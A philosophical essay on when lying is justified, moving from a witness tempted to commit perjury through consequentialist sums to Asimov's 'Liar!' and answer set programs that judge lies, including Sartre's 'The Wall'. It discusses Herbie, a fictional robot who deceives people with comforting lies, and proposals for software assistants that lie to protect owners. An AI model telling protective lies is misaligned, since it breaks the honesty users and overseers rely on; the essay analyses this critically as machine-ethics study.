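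Vera can also appeal to her brother, since the court is about to let the attack on him go unpunished. Hearing that the procedure was fair would not comfort him much. It is less clear that he has a claim to Karl's conviction by any available means. He has a claim to an honest effort by the state to find and convict his attacker. Faked evidence can put even that at risk, because the police stop looking once they have a conviction, but here Karl is the attacker and there is no one else to find. Her brother's claim is therefore as strong as a victim's claim can be, and the objection to her lie must rest on other grounds.

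It might come from the court's right to judge. Courts demand strong evidence, knowing that some guilty people will go free, because a lower standard would convict more innocent ones. Karl's acquittal would be an outcome that the legal system accepts, and by lying Vera would reject it on everyone else's behalf. She could answer that the rule exists to protect the innocent and that Karl is not innocent. That is true, but the court can learn what she knows only through her testimony. If witnesses may adjust their testimony to fit what they know, the court ends up endorsing the most confident witness's conclusion instead of judging the evidence.

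A detective's confidence is also weak evidence that a suspect is guilty. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Touch of Evil*, a commentary on the film, describes Quinlan as a detective who relies on intuition instead of the law, and whose absolute belief in his own promptings leads him into corruption and murder. He was right about Sanchez, but that does not show that he was right about the others. A detective who is right only six times in ten may still trust his intuition, because he will probably remember the times he was right.

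MacIntyre proposed a less strict rule than Augustine's. Under it, we should be truthful in all our relationships and lie only to aggressors, to protect those relationships, when a lie is the least harmful defence that will work. His example is a Dutch housewife under the Nazi occupation who took in a Jewish neighbour's child and lied to an official about whether all the children in her home were hers. He added that a defender who does more harm than defence requires becomes an aggressor herself. Vera's lies do not meet this rule, because Karl has stopped, so defence against him requires no harm, and the court was never an aggressor.

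A retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, can value punishment obtained by fraud if only the suffering matters, since Karl suffers the same in prison whether or not Vera lied. But most people distinguish punishment from a deserved misfortune. If a falling tree had crushed Karl's legs the day after the attack, he might have suffered as much as he deserved, but nobody would have punished him. Punishment also condemns the wrongdoer, and the condemnation is supposed to rest on a finding that he did it. After Vera's lie, the judge tells Karl that a witness saw him, and Karl knows that this is false. He has some reason to resent the trial, which makes him less likely to take the condemnation to heart.

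A defender might say that the condemnation is still true, since Karl did commit the crime, and that plenty of guilty men resent honest trials. This seems right, and it means that fraud reduces what a retributivist can value in the punishment without removing it. But the retributivist has a second problem, because framing someone and lying under oath are also wrongs. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, then so do Quinlan and Vera, who go unpunished if the lie succeeds. A retributivist who lies to make sure that every wrong is punished therefore has to hope that his own wrong isn't. He could avoid this by confessing after the verdict, but that would probably reopen the case.

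### Working out the odds

A consequentialist can put many of these considerations into one sum. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty. Give deserved punishment a value of 10, the punishment of an innocent man a loss of 100, and the damage to trust in testimony a loss of 2, which every lie incurs. Assume that without the lie the suspect goes free, and score that as zero. The expected value of the lie is then

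10p − 100(1 − p) − 2 = 110p − 102

which is positive only if p is greater than 102/110, or about 0.93. At p = 0.95 the terms are 9.5 − 5 − 2, so the lie gains 2.5. At p = 0.90 they are 9 − 10 − 2, so it loses 3. A detective who is 90 per cent sure should leave the shoebox empty, and one who is 95 per cent sure should fill it.

Different losses give different advice:

| Loss for punishing an innocent man | Loss to trust | The lie pays if p exceeds | Result at p = 0.90 | Result at p = 0.95 |
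|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.927 | −3 | +2.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.867 | +2 | +5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.992 | −93 | −42.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.955 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 12 | never | −13 | −7.5 |

People who disagree about Quinlan will accept the arithmetic but dispute the 10, the 100 and the 2. Someone who thinks suffering is never good in itself will replace the 10 with zero, and then lying is never the better choice, even when guilt is certain. Someone who thinks courts lose little when one witness lies will lower the 2. Augustine would refuse to do the sum. MacIntyre objected that talk of weighing truthfulness against a life may only disguise arbitrary choices, and it is fair to ask what could show that 100 is right and 50 is wrong. A consequentialist can reply that any court that convicts people accepts some risk of convicting the innocent, so it already makes such a trade without writing it down.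 That shows the trade is unavoidable but doesn't settle which figures to use, and a program that assigns utilities to lies has to get its figures from somebody.

The model also assumes that not lying has a value of zero, which the film gives reason to doubt. Suppose that a guilty suspect has a 50 per cent chance of confessing without any planted evidence, and that an innocent one never confesses. The lie then adds only 5 to the expected value if the man is guilty, and lying is better than not lying only if p exceeds 102/105, or about 0.97. At 0.95, lying now lowers the expected value by 2.25. Quinlan could have been right about Sanchez's guilt and the value of punishing him, and still have had no good reason to plant the dynamite.

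The detective also has to estimate p, the probability that the suspect is guilty. He usually does this alone, and he cannot ask anyone to check his estimate without revealing his plan. If he already wants a conviction, he only has to raise the estimate from 0.90 to 0.95 for the calculation to support one. A man angry enough to consider framing a suspect is unlikely to notice a shift that small.

Vera's estimate is better founded than most. If she puts the probability of Karl's guilt at 0.99, allowing for some chance that his confession was a boast or a delusion, then lying to the court gains 6.9 on the original figures. Her lie to Karl needs two more numbers. Say that he would confess half the time if he is guilty, and five times in a hundred if he is not, and keep the loss to trust at 2. The expected value is

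5p − 5(1 − p) − 2 = 10p − 7

so the lie pays whenever p exceeds 0.7. At 0.99 it gains only 2.9, because Karl may well keep quiet. It is the less effective lie, but far less dangerous if she is wrong. These inputs are invented, like the others, and the rate at which innocent people confess matters a great deal. At twenty times in a hundred, the threshold would rise to 0.88.

### Judging the act or judging the rule

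The sum so far applies to a single lie, as an act consequentialist would judge it. A rule consequentialist asks instead what would happen if people generally followed the rule that permits the lie. Suppose a police force let its officers plant evidence whenever they were 95 per cent sure, and they did so in a hundred cases. If they are right as often as they expect, 95 of the convicted are guilty and 5 are innocent, and the total is 950 − 500 − 200, a gain of 250. But if they are right only 85 per cent of the time, the total is 850 − 1,500 − 200, a loss of 850.

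The loss to trust would also rise above 2 once jurors learned about the practice, because they would discount evidence from honest officers and acquit some guilty defendants whom true evidence would have convicted. If the loss rises to 5 for each lie, the rule fails by 50 over the hundred cases, even with perfectly calibrated officers. Vargas's discovery also gives every man Quinlan helped to convict, including the guilty ones, grounds to challenge his conviction, so the lies could free people Quinlan framed in order to punish.

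An act consequentialist may reply that these harms come from a policy of lying, not from a single secret lie, and that if this lie would do more good than harm, obeying the rule against it would defeat the rule's purpose. The objection has some force in Vera's case, since she will probably never face the choice again. It has little force in Quinlan's, because he made one apparently justified exception after another until they became the way he worked.

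Vera could narrow the rule to witnesses in her position, as she could narrow her maxim under Kant's test. With enough detail, the rule would cover only her, and judging it would be the same as judging the act. But people can only apply a rule according to what they believe, so in practice hers would permit perjury by anyone who believes he has heard a true confession, including witnesses who misheard or took a drunken boast seriously. Witnesses who hate the defendant and made the confession up would also claim to be following the rule, and a court could not tell them from Vera.

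## Asimov's "Liar!": a robot with one absolute rule

Unlike Vera's rule for witnesses, which needed one condition after another, the robot's rule in Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!" has none. The robot may not injure a human being, and he keeps lying to people to obey that rule. The story appeared in the May 1941 issue of the science-fiction magazine Astounding.

The robot, Herbie, can read minds because something went wrong during his assembly. The people looking for the fault include the psychologist Susan Calvin, the director Alfred Lanning and the mathematician Peter Bogert. As LitCharts' *Herbie Character Analysis* recounts, Herbie sees that Calvin is in love with a colleague, Milton Ashe, and falsely tells her that Ashe loves her too. He also falsely tells Bogert that Lanning is resigning as director and that Bogert will replace him.

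Ashe tells Calvin that he is marrying someone else. Herbie tries to persuade her that she is dreaming, and she realises that he has been lying. Bogert states the law built into every robot: "On no conditions is a human being to be injured in any way," even if another human orders it. Herbie can read minds, so he sees hurt feelings and disappointed hopes, and he counts these as injuries. He tells people what they want to hear, and these are protective lies because he tells them to prevent pain.

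Calvin then asks him what went wrong in his assembly. He knows but won't say, because Lanning and Bogert would lose face if a machine solved a problem they could not. They offer to leave so that he can tell Calvin alone, but he answers that they would still know where the solution came from. Calvin points out that they want the solution, so withholding it hurts them too. She keeps repeating both halves of the dilemma, backing him against a wall, until he screams and collapses, and he never speaks again.

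### Why Herbie has no permitted option

The list below gives Herbie's options. He does not consider the last two in this scene, but his earlier lies suggest them.

| Option | Injury | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone the solution | Lanning and Bogert lose face | Forbidden |
| Tell Calvin alone | They lose face anyway, because they know the source | Forbidden |
| Say nothing | They go without an answer they want and know he has | Forbidden |
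| Claim not to know | The same, since he has just admitted that he knows | Forbidden |
| Invent a solution | They are disappointed when it fails | Forbidden |

The ban rules out every option that injures somebody, and all of Herbie's options do, so none remains. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to show that Herbie has a permissible choice has to deny that one of the options injures anyone.

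Silence is the best candidate for a way out. A few minutes earlier, Lanning asks Herbie whether he, Lanning, has resigned, while Bogert stands there hoping that he has. Herbie shakes his head very faintly and says nothing more, and he does not break down. Calvin rules out silence by arguing that it injures people too. Under Asimov's later version of the law, a robot could not defend its silence by saying that it injures nobody and merely fails to help, because that version also forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction.

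Even when Herbie first lied to Calvin, every option may have broken his rule. The truth about Ashe would have hurt her at once, and silence would have left her longing for him. The lie hurt her later, and probably more. Herbie could read Ashe's mind too, so he could presumably have foreseen his marriage. He could carry on only by ignoring the pain that his lie would cause later.

Herbie screams and collapses in Asimov's story, but a real robot in his position would not necessarily do so. A program that searches for a permitted action and finds none can report the failure, pick an action at random or do nothing.

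### How two duties become every duty

Calvin argues that the ban on hurting people gives Herbie two conflicting duties. He must not tell, because telling would hurt people, but he must also tell, because staying silent would hurt them too. If O means "it is obligatory that" and t means "Herbie tells", then both Ot and O¬t apply to him.

Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, does not allow Herbie to be obliged both to tell and not to tell. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* traces this to the axiom Op → Pp, which means that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. If Herbie ought to tell, then he may tell, which contradicts his obligation not to. Logicians also explain the axiom with possible worlds. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, and the axiom guarantees that at least one world is acceptable. For Herbie, an acceptable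 world would be one in which he both tells and does not tell, which is impossible.

Dropping the axiom makes matters worse. Applied to Herbie, Wright's proof runs as follows:

1. Ot. He ought to tell.
2. O¬t. He ought not to tell.
3. O(t ∧ ¬t). Two duties combine into a duty to do both things.
4. (t ∧ ¬t) → q. In classical logic, a contradiction implies any statement q.
5. O(t ∧ ¬t) → Oq. If one thing implies another, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second.
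6. Oq.

Since q can be anything, Herbie now has a duty to paint the laboratory green, and another not to.

Logicians can block the proof, for instance by letting duties combine at step 3 only when it is possible to fulfil both. Herbie then keeps his two original duties without acquiring absurd ones, but he is no closer to knowing what to do. Wright objects to such logics for this reason. Suppose one statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has killed someone. The court still has to decide whether to punish her. It can write an exception into one of the statutes or rank one above the other, but a logic that only prevents absurd duties does not require it to do either.

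Legal duties can conflict. In Wright's example, an agency puts up a stop sign in front of a military base where stopping is illegal. Kant denied that duties could ever conflict, and Wright treats this claim as a demand that lawmakers remove such conflicts, not as a description of the law. Whoever wrote Herbie's law left such a conflict in it.

### Three repairs

One fix is to rank the rules. Asimov's later robots obey three laws in order of priority: a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders; and it must protect itself. In the story "Runaround", a robot called Speedy is stuck between an order to fetch selenium and the need to protect himself. According to Robohub, his custodians put themselves in danger and tell him that they will die without the selenium. The First Law then overrides the other two, and Speedy recovers.

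This cannot help Herbie, because both of his duties come from the same law. Somebody would have to split that law into kinds of harm and rank them, perhaps placing hurt pride above frustrated curiosity, but the phrase "in any way" is no basis for choosing that order over the reverse. Default rules can implement such a ranking, but a programmer must still specify which duty overrides the other.

Another way to repair the law is to weigh the harms. Suppose that losing face does Lanning and Bogert 3 units of harm each, and going without the solution does them 2 each. Telling them then does 6 units of harm and silence does 4, so Herbie should keep quiet. If going without the solution does them 5 units each, silence does 10 and he should speak. The law doesn't specify how much each harm counts, and as written it treats hurt pride the same as serious physical injury.

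If harm is defined this broadly, a robot seems to have to weigh some harms against others. In *On Laws of Robotics*, the novelist Robert J. Sawyer argues that taking away someone's job is harm in Asimov's sense, so a robot that followed the laws could never replace a worker. A robot that weighed harms could sometimes replace one. It might also have told Calvin the truth about Ashe, if it gave her later pain as much weight as her present pain.

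A more modest repair keeps the ban whenever a harmless option exists, even if a small injury would do a lot of good, and permits the least violation when there is none. But "least" is hard to define. If Herbie counts injured people, telling injures two and silence injures the same two, so he could toss a coin, which would have saved him. But counting people is already a way of ranking harms, and it ignores how badly each person is hurt. Herbie would also toss a coin if one option embarrassed two men and the other killed them.

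Wright proposes that a program list the consistent sets of conclusions and require a choice of exactly one. Herbie has two such sets, one in which he must tell and one in which he must not. A more cautious program would accept only what the sets have in common. It would reach no conclusion about telling, and if it therefore said nothing, it would have followed one of the two sets without choosing it. In law, Wright wants a legitimate public authority to settle such conflicts. Lanning, the obvious authority over Herbie, tells him to speak, but the First Law forbids Herbie to injure people even under orders.

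### Calvin's revenge

When Lanning accuses Calvin of breaking Herbie on purpose, she answers, "What if I did?" and adds, "He deserved it." This is revenge in Rosebury's sense, since she acts out of resentment. Yet she doesn't lie. She believes that both speech and silence will hurt the two men, and within the story she is right. A program that enforced a ban on lying would therefore flag Herbie's attempt to be kind but not Calvin's attempt to destroy him.

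Asimov's ban on harm doesn't cover what Calvin does to Herbie, since it binds only robots and protects only humans. A programmer could extend it to bind humans and protect robots too. If every injury counts, Calvin breaks the extended rule, but so does any judge who sends a criminal to prison. If deserved injuries don't count, the judge doesn't break it, and whether Calvin does depends on whether Herbie deserved his injury.

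Herbie probably did not deserve his punishment. In *Asimov’s “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson writes that an agent is morally responsible only if it intended the act and could, in some sense, have done otherwise. Herbie intended to lie, but he protests that he had to, and this seems true given how he was built. Calvin could have argued that he would go on misleading people and had to be stopped. That would be a reason to switch him off, though hardly to torment him. Instead she said he deserved it, which is harder to defend.

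How Asimov's law treats deserved harm matters even more in Vera's case. Suppose that Herbie had heard Karl's confession and had to answer the court in her place. Saying yes would put Karl in prison, while saying no or staying silent would free him and distress Vera's brother. If every injury counts, Herbie again has no permitted answer. If hurt feelings do not count, he may say no or stay silent, but he may not say yes.

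Now suppose the rule covers hurt feelings but exempts deserved injuries. Karl's imprisonment no longer counts but the brother's distress does, so Herbie must commit perjury by saying yes, unless deceiving a judge counts as injuring him. By the same reasoning, Herbie would have to lie to Karl about the imaginary camera. A ban on harm does not forbid lying, and a programmer who exempts deserved harm removes the only part of the ban that prevented these lies.

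### Asimov's laws as a basis for machine ethics

Anderson argues that Asimov used "The Bicentennial Man" to reject his own laws of robotics, which people often suppose are the rules machine ethics needs. In the story, bullies order a robot called Andrew to take himself apart. He has to obey because the laws rank obedience above his own survival, and he cannot resist because he might hurt them. Andrew appears to suffer, is aware of himself and wants to be free. Anderson thinks that Andrew meets most, if not all, of the conditions philosophers have proposed for moral standing, and that laws that make him a slave are therefore immoral.

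Anderson then assumes, for the sake of argument, that real robots would have no moral standing. Kant thought the same of animals, but he still opposed cruelty to them because he believed that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. Anderson extends this argument to robots that resemble human beings. Laws that let people mistreat such robots would not have stopped Calvin, and they are bad laws if the mistreatment would make us treat one another worse, whatever moral standing the robots have.

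Anderson also believes, like the philosopher W. D. Ross, that any theory built on a single absolute duty is too simple. She prefers the approach of MedEthEx, a medical adviser that learns from cases which of several duties should prevail. Herbie's breakdown illustrates her complaint well, but having several duties would not alone have saved him, and Anderson acknowledges that Ross left no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties.

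Asimov's defenders can reply that he wrote the stories to show the laws going wrong. Alignment Forum's *Machine Ethics* says they show how often the seemingly secure laws could fail. The critic James Gunn, quoted in *Three Laws of Robotics*, called the stories "twenty-nine variations upon a theme" and centred his analysis on the laws' ambiguity. This is a fair defence of Asimov, but it doesn't answer Anderson, who agrees that Asimov rejected the laws and is criticising people who would adopt them.

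An invented failure can count against a rule. If someone claims that a robot with an absolute ban on harm will always have a permissible action, one coherent counterexample refutes the claim, even though Asimov made it up. A story can also expose a distinction that the author of a rule has missed, as "Liar!" does with bodily injury and hurt feelings. The problem doesn't depend on telepathy. Asimov Reviews asks whether an ordinary robot would have behaved like Herbie if Calvin had announced that she was suffering from unrequited love. If the law covers injury "in any way", the ordinary robot probably should have.

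Stories are much weaker evidence about what usually happens, or why, because the author decides both. The same review calls Calvin a plot device whose loneliness serves to force Herbie to lie. Her reaction doesn't show how many people would prefer a comforting lie. Anderson's argument about cruelty has the same problem. She cites the bullies' later insult to the man who rescues Andrew as evidence that mistreating robots leads to mistreating people. But Asimov wrote the insult, and finding out whether tormenting robots makes people crueller to one another would require studying real people.

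## Sartre's prisoner and the programs that judge his lies

Herbie's law had no exceptions, but most people who defend a rule against lying allow some. A programmer who writes that rule for a machine therefore needs a language that can handle exceptions. Ganascia (2007) used answer set programming to model the case of Constant's murderer in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, including Ganascia, 2026) applies a larger program to a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner tells a lie that turns out to be true.

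### How a rule gets an exception

An answer set program consists of facts and rules. Three lines are enough for a rule against lying with one exception, if we read `:-` as "if":

```
lie(story).
wrong(L) :- lie(L), not excused(L).
excused(L) :- protects(L).
```

Vera's story about the camera is a lie. By default, a lie is wrong if it is `not` excused, and protecting somebody is an excuse. Here `not` means that the program cannot derive what follows it.

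A solver runs the program by looking for answer sets, which contain every conclusion the rules support and no others. If the solver guesses that the story is a lie and is wrong, nothing in the guess excuses the story, so the default rule applies. The rules then produce exactly those two conclusions, so the guess is an answer set. If the solver guesses only that the story is a lie, the guess fails because the default rule adds that the story is wrong.

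Adding the fact `protects(story)` gives the story an excuse, so the default rule stops applying and the conclusion that the story is wrong no longer follows. Logicians call a system "non-monotonic" if a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Ethical rules seem to need such a system, since one more fact about a lie can change what people think of it.

Answer set programs also have an ordinary negation, written `-`, which Ganascia distinguishes from `not`. The condition `not guilty(karl)` holds when nothing in the program shows that Karl is guilty, whereas `-guilty(karl)` requires proof that he is innocent. A court that frees Karl for lack of evidence relies on something like `not`.

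Some programs have several answer sets. Given only the rules `speak :- not silent` and `silent :- not speak`, a solver returns one set in which a person speaks and one in which she is silent, with no preference between them. Programmers use such pairs of rules to represent choices, and can remove unwanted answer sets with a constraint, which is a rule with nothing before the `:-`. For example, adding `:- silent` removes the set in which she is silent.

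### Three programs for one murderer

Ganascia had a practical reason for writing programs about lying. He had heard a talk about "elves", software secretaries that managed people's diaries, one of which rang its owner at three in the morning to report that his ten o'clock flight was late. A more discreet assistant might sometimes have to lie to protect its owner's privacy. In a conference abstract, Ganascia proposed that such agents follow conflicting rules, with the most specific one taking precedence. For example, an agent must tell the truth unless the listener doesn't deserve it.

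In Ganascia's test case, "I" has to answer a murderer, and telling him the truth will lead to a friend's death. Ganascia wrote one program each for the views of Aristotle, Kant and Constant.

The Aristotelian program selects an act that is not unjust, and it compares acts by their worst consequences. The worst consequence of telling the truth is a murder, and that of lying is only the lie itself, because the program counts every act as a consequence of itself. Under the values Ganascia supplied, a lie or a murder counts as worse than anything else unless the programmer has declared it better. He had not ranked the two against each other, so each counted as worse than the other, and the program could treat either telling the truth or lying as just. Half of its answer sets had the prisoner tell the truth, and half had him lie.

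This even split means only that the program's rules exclude neither act, not that the two are equally good or that each has a 50 per cent chance of being right. When Ganascia added one line declaring a lie better than a murder, every answer set that included telling the truth disappeared. He admitted that no general principle supports the line and that the programmer simply has to write it.

For the Kantian program, Ganascia removed the values and required "my" maxim to be one that everybody could share. If my maxim is to answer questions with lies, then so is everybody else's. The program classes anyone with such a maxim as untrustworthy, and a constraint removes every answer set in which nobody is trustworthy. The program therefore requires me to tell the murderer the truth. (The conference paper prints one of these rules with a "not" that seems to reverse its meaning, presumably by mistake.)

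The program rejects a right to lie, but it can still represent someone who lies. Ganascia added a man called Peter, who lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. The program accepts this because I can still trust others, even though I cannot trust Peter. It would reject the same policy as my own maxim, because everybody would then share it.

The program is too strict because it treats a person with one policy of lying as untrustworthy about everything. Peter lies only to save lives, and most people would still trust him to tell them the time. The program condemns a right to lie to murderers for the same reason that it condemns a right to lie whenever one likes. This repeats a weakness in Kant's essay, where he claimed that the smallest exception would undermine all contracts.

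In the program for Constant, every statement has a hearer as well as a speaker. Ganascia thought this revealed a real difference between the two men, since Kant treated a statement as a public act and Constant treated it as communication between particular people. The program's principles include telling a hearer the truth unless he is undeserving and lying to him if he is, and all its answer sets contain the lie.

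Ganascia pointed out that the program reaches this result even though nobody has declared a lie better than denouncing a friend. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the program for Constant seems to keep the Aristotelian program's values, which rate murder and lying each as worse than the other. The Aristotelian program uses both comparisons and ends in a tie, while the program for Constant uses only the one that makes murder worse.

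The program also uses that comparison alone to decide whether a hearer "does not deserve the truth". He does not deserve it if the worst consequence of telling him the truth is worse than lying to him, whether or not he has done anything wrong. This is faithful to Constant, but the word "deserve" is misleading here.

Suppose the programmer declares it worse for a violent man to go free than for someone to lie. Karl would go free if Vera admitted to him that there was no camera, or if she told the court that she did not see him, so neither Karl nor the court deserves the truth. The program permits both lies for the same reason, and what Karl did affects the result only through the programmer's ranking.

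### Leaving the exception to a court

In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) examined the code in the journal version of these programs, Ganascia's (2007) *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*. She objected that the answer sets of the Aristotelian and Kantian programs only reflect moral choices Ganascia made while writing them. She also thought neither program represented its philosopher well, since Aristotle's ethics is about good judgment and Kant would have rejected a version of his test that relies on bad consequences. She preferred the program for Constant because it shows how a principled exception changes a result. However, she noted that Constant's rule might also permit telling the murderer the truth, which no answer set allows for.

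Some of this criticism is hard to avoid, because every program reflects its programmer's choices. Ganascia never hid the line about murder. One of his stated aims was to make the assumptions of ethical theories clear, and the Aristotelian program does that rather well, since it shows that the theory gives no verdict until someone ranks the two wrongs. Wright's criticism is stronger on Kant, because a reader who wants to know what Kant's theory implies learns little from a program that tests something else.

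Ganascia later made a similar complaint. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) criticised programs that have moral answers built in, for instance by labelling an act as an intentional killing. They wanted the program to work out what an act causes from a model of actions and a model of causes, neither of which contains any ethics. A model of the good then assigns values to the results, and a model of the right determines which acts are permissible. This separation makes it easier to see where a verdict came from, but somebody still has to supply the values.

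Wright mainly objected that Ganascia had mixed law with ethics. On her reading, Kant's essay concerns a legal duty to be truthful in official declarations, and its closest modern parallel is a witness who might commit perjury to protect an innocent person. Such a legal duty takes priority over ethical reasons for breaking it. Since she wants a public authority to settle conflicts between legal duties, she wrote a program that displays the conflict and leaves the choice to a court.

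Her program has three rules:

- It is obligatory to tell the truth in testimony.
- It is permissible to lie out of philanthropy.
- It is obligatory to lie out of philanthropy.

She used "philanthropy" to mean preventing harm, and warned that no such legal duty is plausible at common law. She included the duty only to create a conflict. Wright pairs each rule with a second one that allows it to give way. For testimony, the first rule makes telling the truth obligatory unless that rule is shown to give way, and the second makes the first give way unless telling the truth is shown to be obligatory. Like the pair for speaking and keeping silent, this pair produces some answer sets in which the first rule holds and others in which it doesn't.

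Each of the three rules can hold or give way, so there are eight combinations. If the duty to testify truthfully holds, both rules about philanthropy must give way, which eliminates three combinations. A fourth is inconsistent because it makes lying obligatory but not permissible, and Wright excludes a fifth, in which every rule gives way and there is no ruling. That leaves three possible rulings: the witness must tell the truth, she must lie, or she may lie.

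Wright then gave the rules about philanthropy a possible exception for perjury, and the rule about testimony a possible exception for philanthropic lies. The three rulings stayed the same, but each now had a reason that a court could adopt. If the court decides that philanthropy never excuses perjury, the programmer makes that exception strict, and only the duty to tell the truth remains. Kant would have reached the same result more directly by allowing no exceptions to the rule about testimony.

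If Vera is under oath, her false yes is perjury under Wright's definitions. The lie prevents no harm, because Karl will not offend again, so the rules about philanthropy do not apply and the only ruling is that she must tell the truth. To create a conflict, a programmer would have to add a rule permitting lies that bring about deserved punishment. The program would then display two possible rulings, and a court would choose between them. Since Vera means to deceive the court, it would presumably not permit the lie.

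Vera's lie to Karl is not testimony and prevents no harm, so none of the rules applies. Since Wright requires at least one ruling, the program has no answer set. This is reasonable for a program about legal duties, but it doesn't answer the ethical question about version 2.

### A lie that turned out true

Sartre's short story "The Wall" first appeared in 1937, according to EBSCO's *The Wall by Jean-Paul Sartre*, and Icard and colleagues cite the 1939 book edition. During the Spanish Civil War, the fascist Falangists condemn the anarchist Pablo Ibbieta to death. He spends the night in a cellar with two other prisoners, and in the morning soldiers take the other two out and shoot them. Two officers then offer Pablo his life if he tells them where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding.

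Pablo says he doesn't know and thought Gris was in Madrid. The officers give him fifteen minutes to reconsider. He believes Gris is staying with cousins outside the town, but he tells them to look in the cemetery. Gris, however, has quarrelled with his cousin and moved to the cemetery. The Falangists find him in the gravediggers' hut and kill him. They don't shoot Pablo, and when he hears why, he laughs until he cries.

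Kant had imagined a similar case, in which a householder lies to a murderer to protect a friend, but the friend has slipped out and the lie sends the murderer to him. The critic K. W. Sweeney, whom Icard and colleagues cite, argued that Sartre based his story on Kant's examples.

Icard and colleagues keep two lists of facts, one for what Pablo believes and one for what is true. On Pablo's list, Ramon is at his family's house, while on the other he is at the cemetery. Comparing a statement with both lists gives four types:

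| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
| The speaker does not believe it | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

The answer "Madrid" is an objective lie, and the answer "the cemetery" is an erroneous lie. If Pablo had betrayed Ramon by naming the family's house, he would have told an erroneous truth, and Ramon would have lived.

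The program treats a statement as a lie if it is not on the list of the speaker's beliefs. The traditional definition and Sakama and colleagues' formula both require an intention to deceive, but the program does not represent one, so it would count a joke as a lie. It also treats everything missing from Pablo's list as something he believes is false. If he had no idea where Ramon was and guessed the cemetery, the program would classify his guess as a lie.

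### What each answer causes

The program derives the results of Pablo's answer from causal rules. In words, the main ones are:

- If Pablo says that Ramon is at some place, and the Falangists find this credible, they search there.
- If Ramon is there, they kill him.
- If he isn't, they harm Pablo for lying, unless he has escaped.
- Pablo escapes if he runs away while they are searching Madrid.

They may also harm him if he refuses to answer, gives an answer they don't believe, or tries to escape and fails. A killing has a utility of −4 and a harm −3.

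The program applies the rules once to Pablo's beliefs, which gives the results he expects, and once to the facts, which gives the actual results. One further difference between the lists matters here. Pablo expects the Falangists to believe that Ramon is in Madrid, but in fact they don't. Icard and colleagues print only some of their causal rules, but worked by hand, those rules and the listed reasons for harm give these totals:

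| Pablo's choice | Total on his beliefs | Total on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Names the family's house | −4 | −3 |
| Names the cemetery | −3 | −4 |
| Names Madrid and stays | −3 | −3 |
| Names Madrid and runs away | 0 | −3 at best |
| Says nothing | −3 | −3 |

The utilities are crude. The program adds them up, so harming two people scores −6, which is worse than killing one. This doesn't affect Pablo's case, where each choice leads to at most one death or about one beating, but it would matter with more victims.

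### Five verdicts on Pablo

Icard and colleagues apply five moral theories to these results. Deontologism forbids enabling killing and being dishonest, without exception. Principialism, their name for Constant's position, keeps both duties but allows exceptions to honesty. Its hostile-hearer version lets Pablo lie to someone who does not deserve the truth, such as a murderer, and its outcome version lets him lie if he expects honesty to turn out worse. Expected consequentialism permits the choice with the best total given Pablo's beliefs, and actual consequentialism permits the one with the best total given the facts.

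| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Principialism, hostile-hearer version | Permitted | Permitted |
| Principialism, outcome version | Permitted | Permitted |
| Expected consequentialism | Permitted if he then runs away | Forbidden |
| Actual consequentialism | Permitted | Forbidden |

Both versions of principialism permit both lies. One permits them because the Falangists are murderers and so do not deserve the truth. The other permits them because Pablo expects the truth to have worse consequences (rated 4) than either lie (rated at most 3).

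Expected consequentialism forbids the cemetery lie only because Pablo has a better choice, which is to name Madrid and run. If he had no chance to escape, both lies would have an expected harm of 3 given his beliefs, and the theory would permit both. Actual consequentialism permits "Madrid", although the Falangists harm Pablo for it, because nothing else would have turned out better. It would also have permitted him to name the family's house while believing this would get Ramon killed. The theory may therefore help identify which choice happened to turn out best, but it is a poor guide to what Pablo should have done and a worse guide to whether he deserves blame.

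The deontological verdict on the lies is what one would expect of Kant, but Icard and colleagues added the maxim against enabling killing to show how duties can conflict. Silence would break neither maxim. But if Pablo has to answer, this maxim forbids him to say where he thinks Ramon is, and the maxim of honesty forbids him to name anywhere else, so, like Herbie, he has no permitted answer. Kant would not have accepted this, since he thought the householder's truthful answer does not wrong the friend.

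An earlier version of the program gave different verdicts. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), a set of slides from March 2025, reported that the outcome version of principialism forbade the cemetery lie and that actual consequentialism forbade both lies. The plot was the same, but the outcome version then also required that the hearer not deserve the truth, and actual consequentialism added up the consequences of both lies together. Neither encoding is obviously a mistake, which supports Wright's point that a verdict can depend on the programmer's choices. It would be unwise to cite either set of results as what these theories imply about Pablo.

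The program also simplifies Sartre's plot, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. They treat both lies as benevolent attempts to protect Ramon. Sartre's Pablo refuses to betray Ramon, but he attributes this to stubbornness, and he mentions the cemetery because he wants to see pompous men run about among the graves. He says he feels malicious. These men have just shot his companions, so his lie could be a small act of revenge, though he never calls it that. The program would return the same verdicts for a loyal Pablo and a vengeful one, since both have the same beliefs and say the same words.

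### The friend who is no murderer

Icard and colleagues tested the program on two variants of the story, changing only the facts and keeping the same rules. They took this as a sign that the program can handle new situations.

In one variant, the Falangists do believe that Ramon is in Madrid. They search for him there, and Pablo escapes. Icard and colleagues correctly say that principialism permits both lies here, while expected consequentialism singles out "Madrid", but this was already true of the original case. The variant changes what the Falangists believe, whereas expected consequentialism depends on what Pablo thinks they will believe, which stays the same. The actual result of naming Madrid and running should change, rising from −3 at best to 0.

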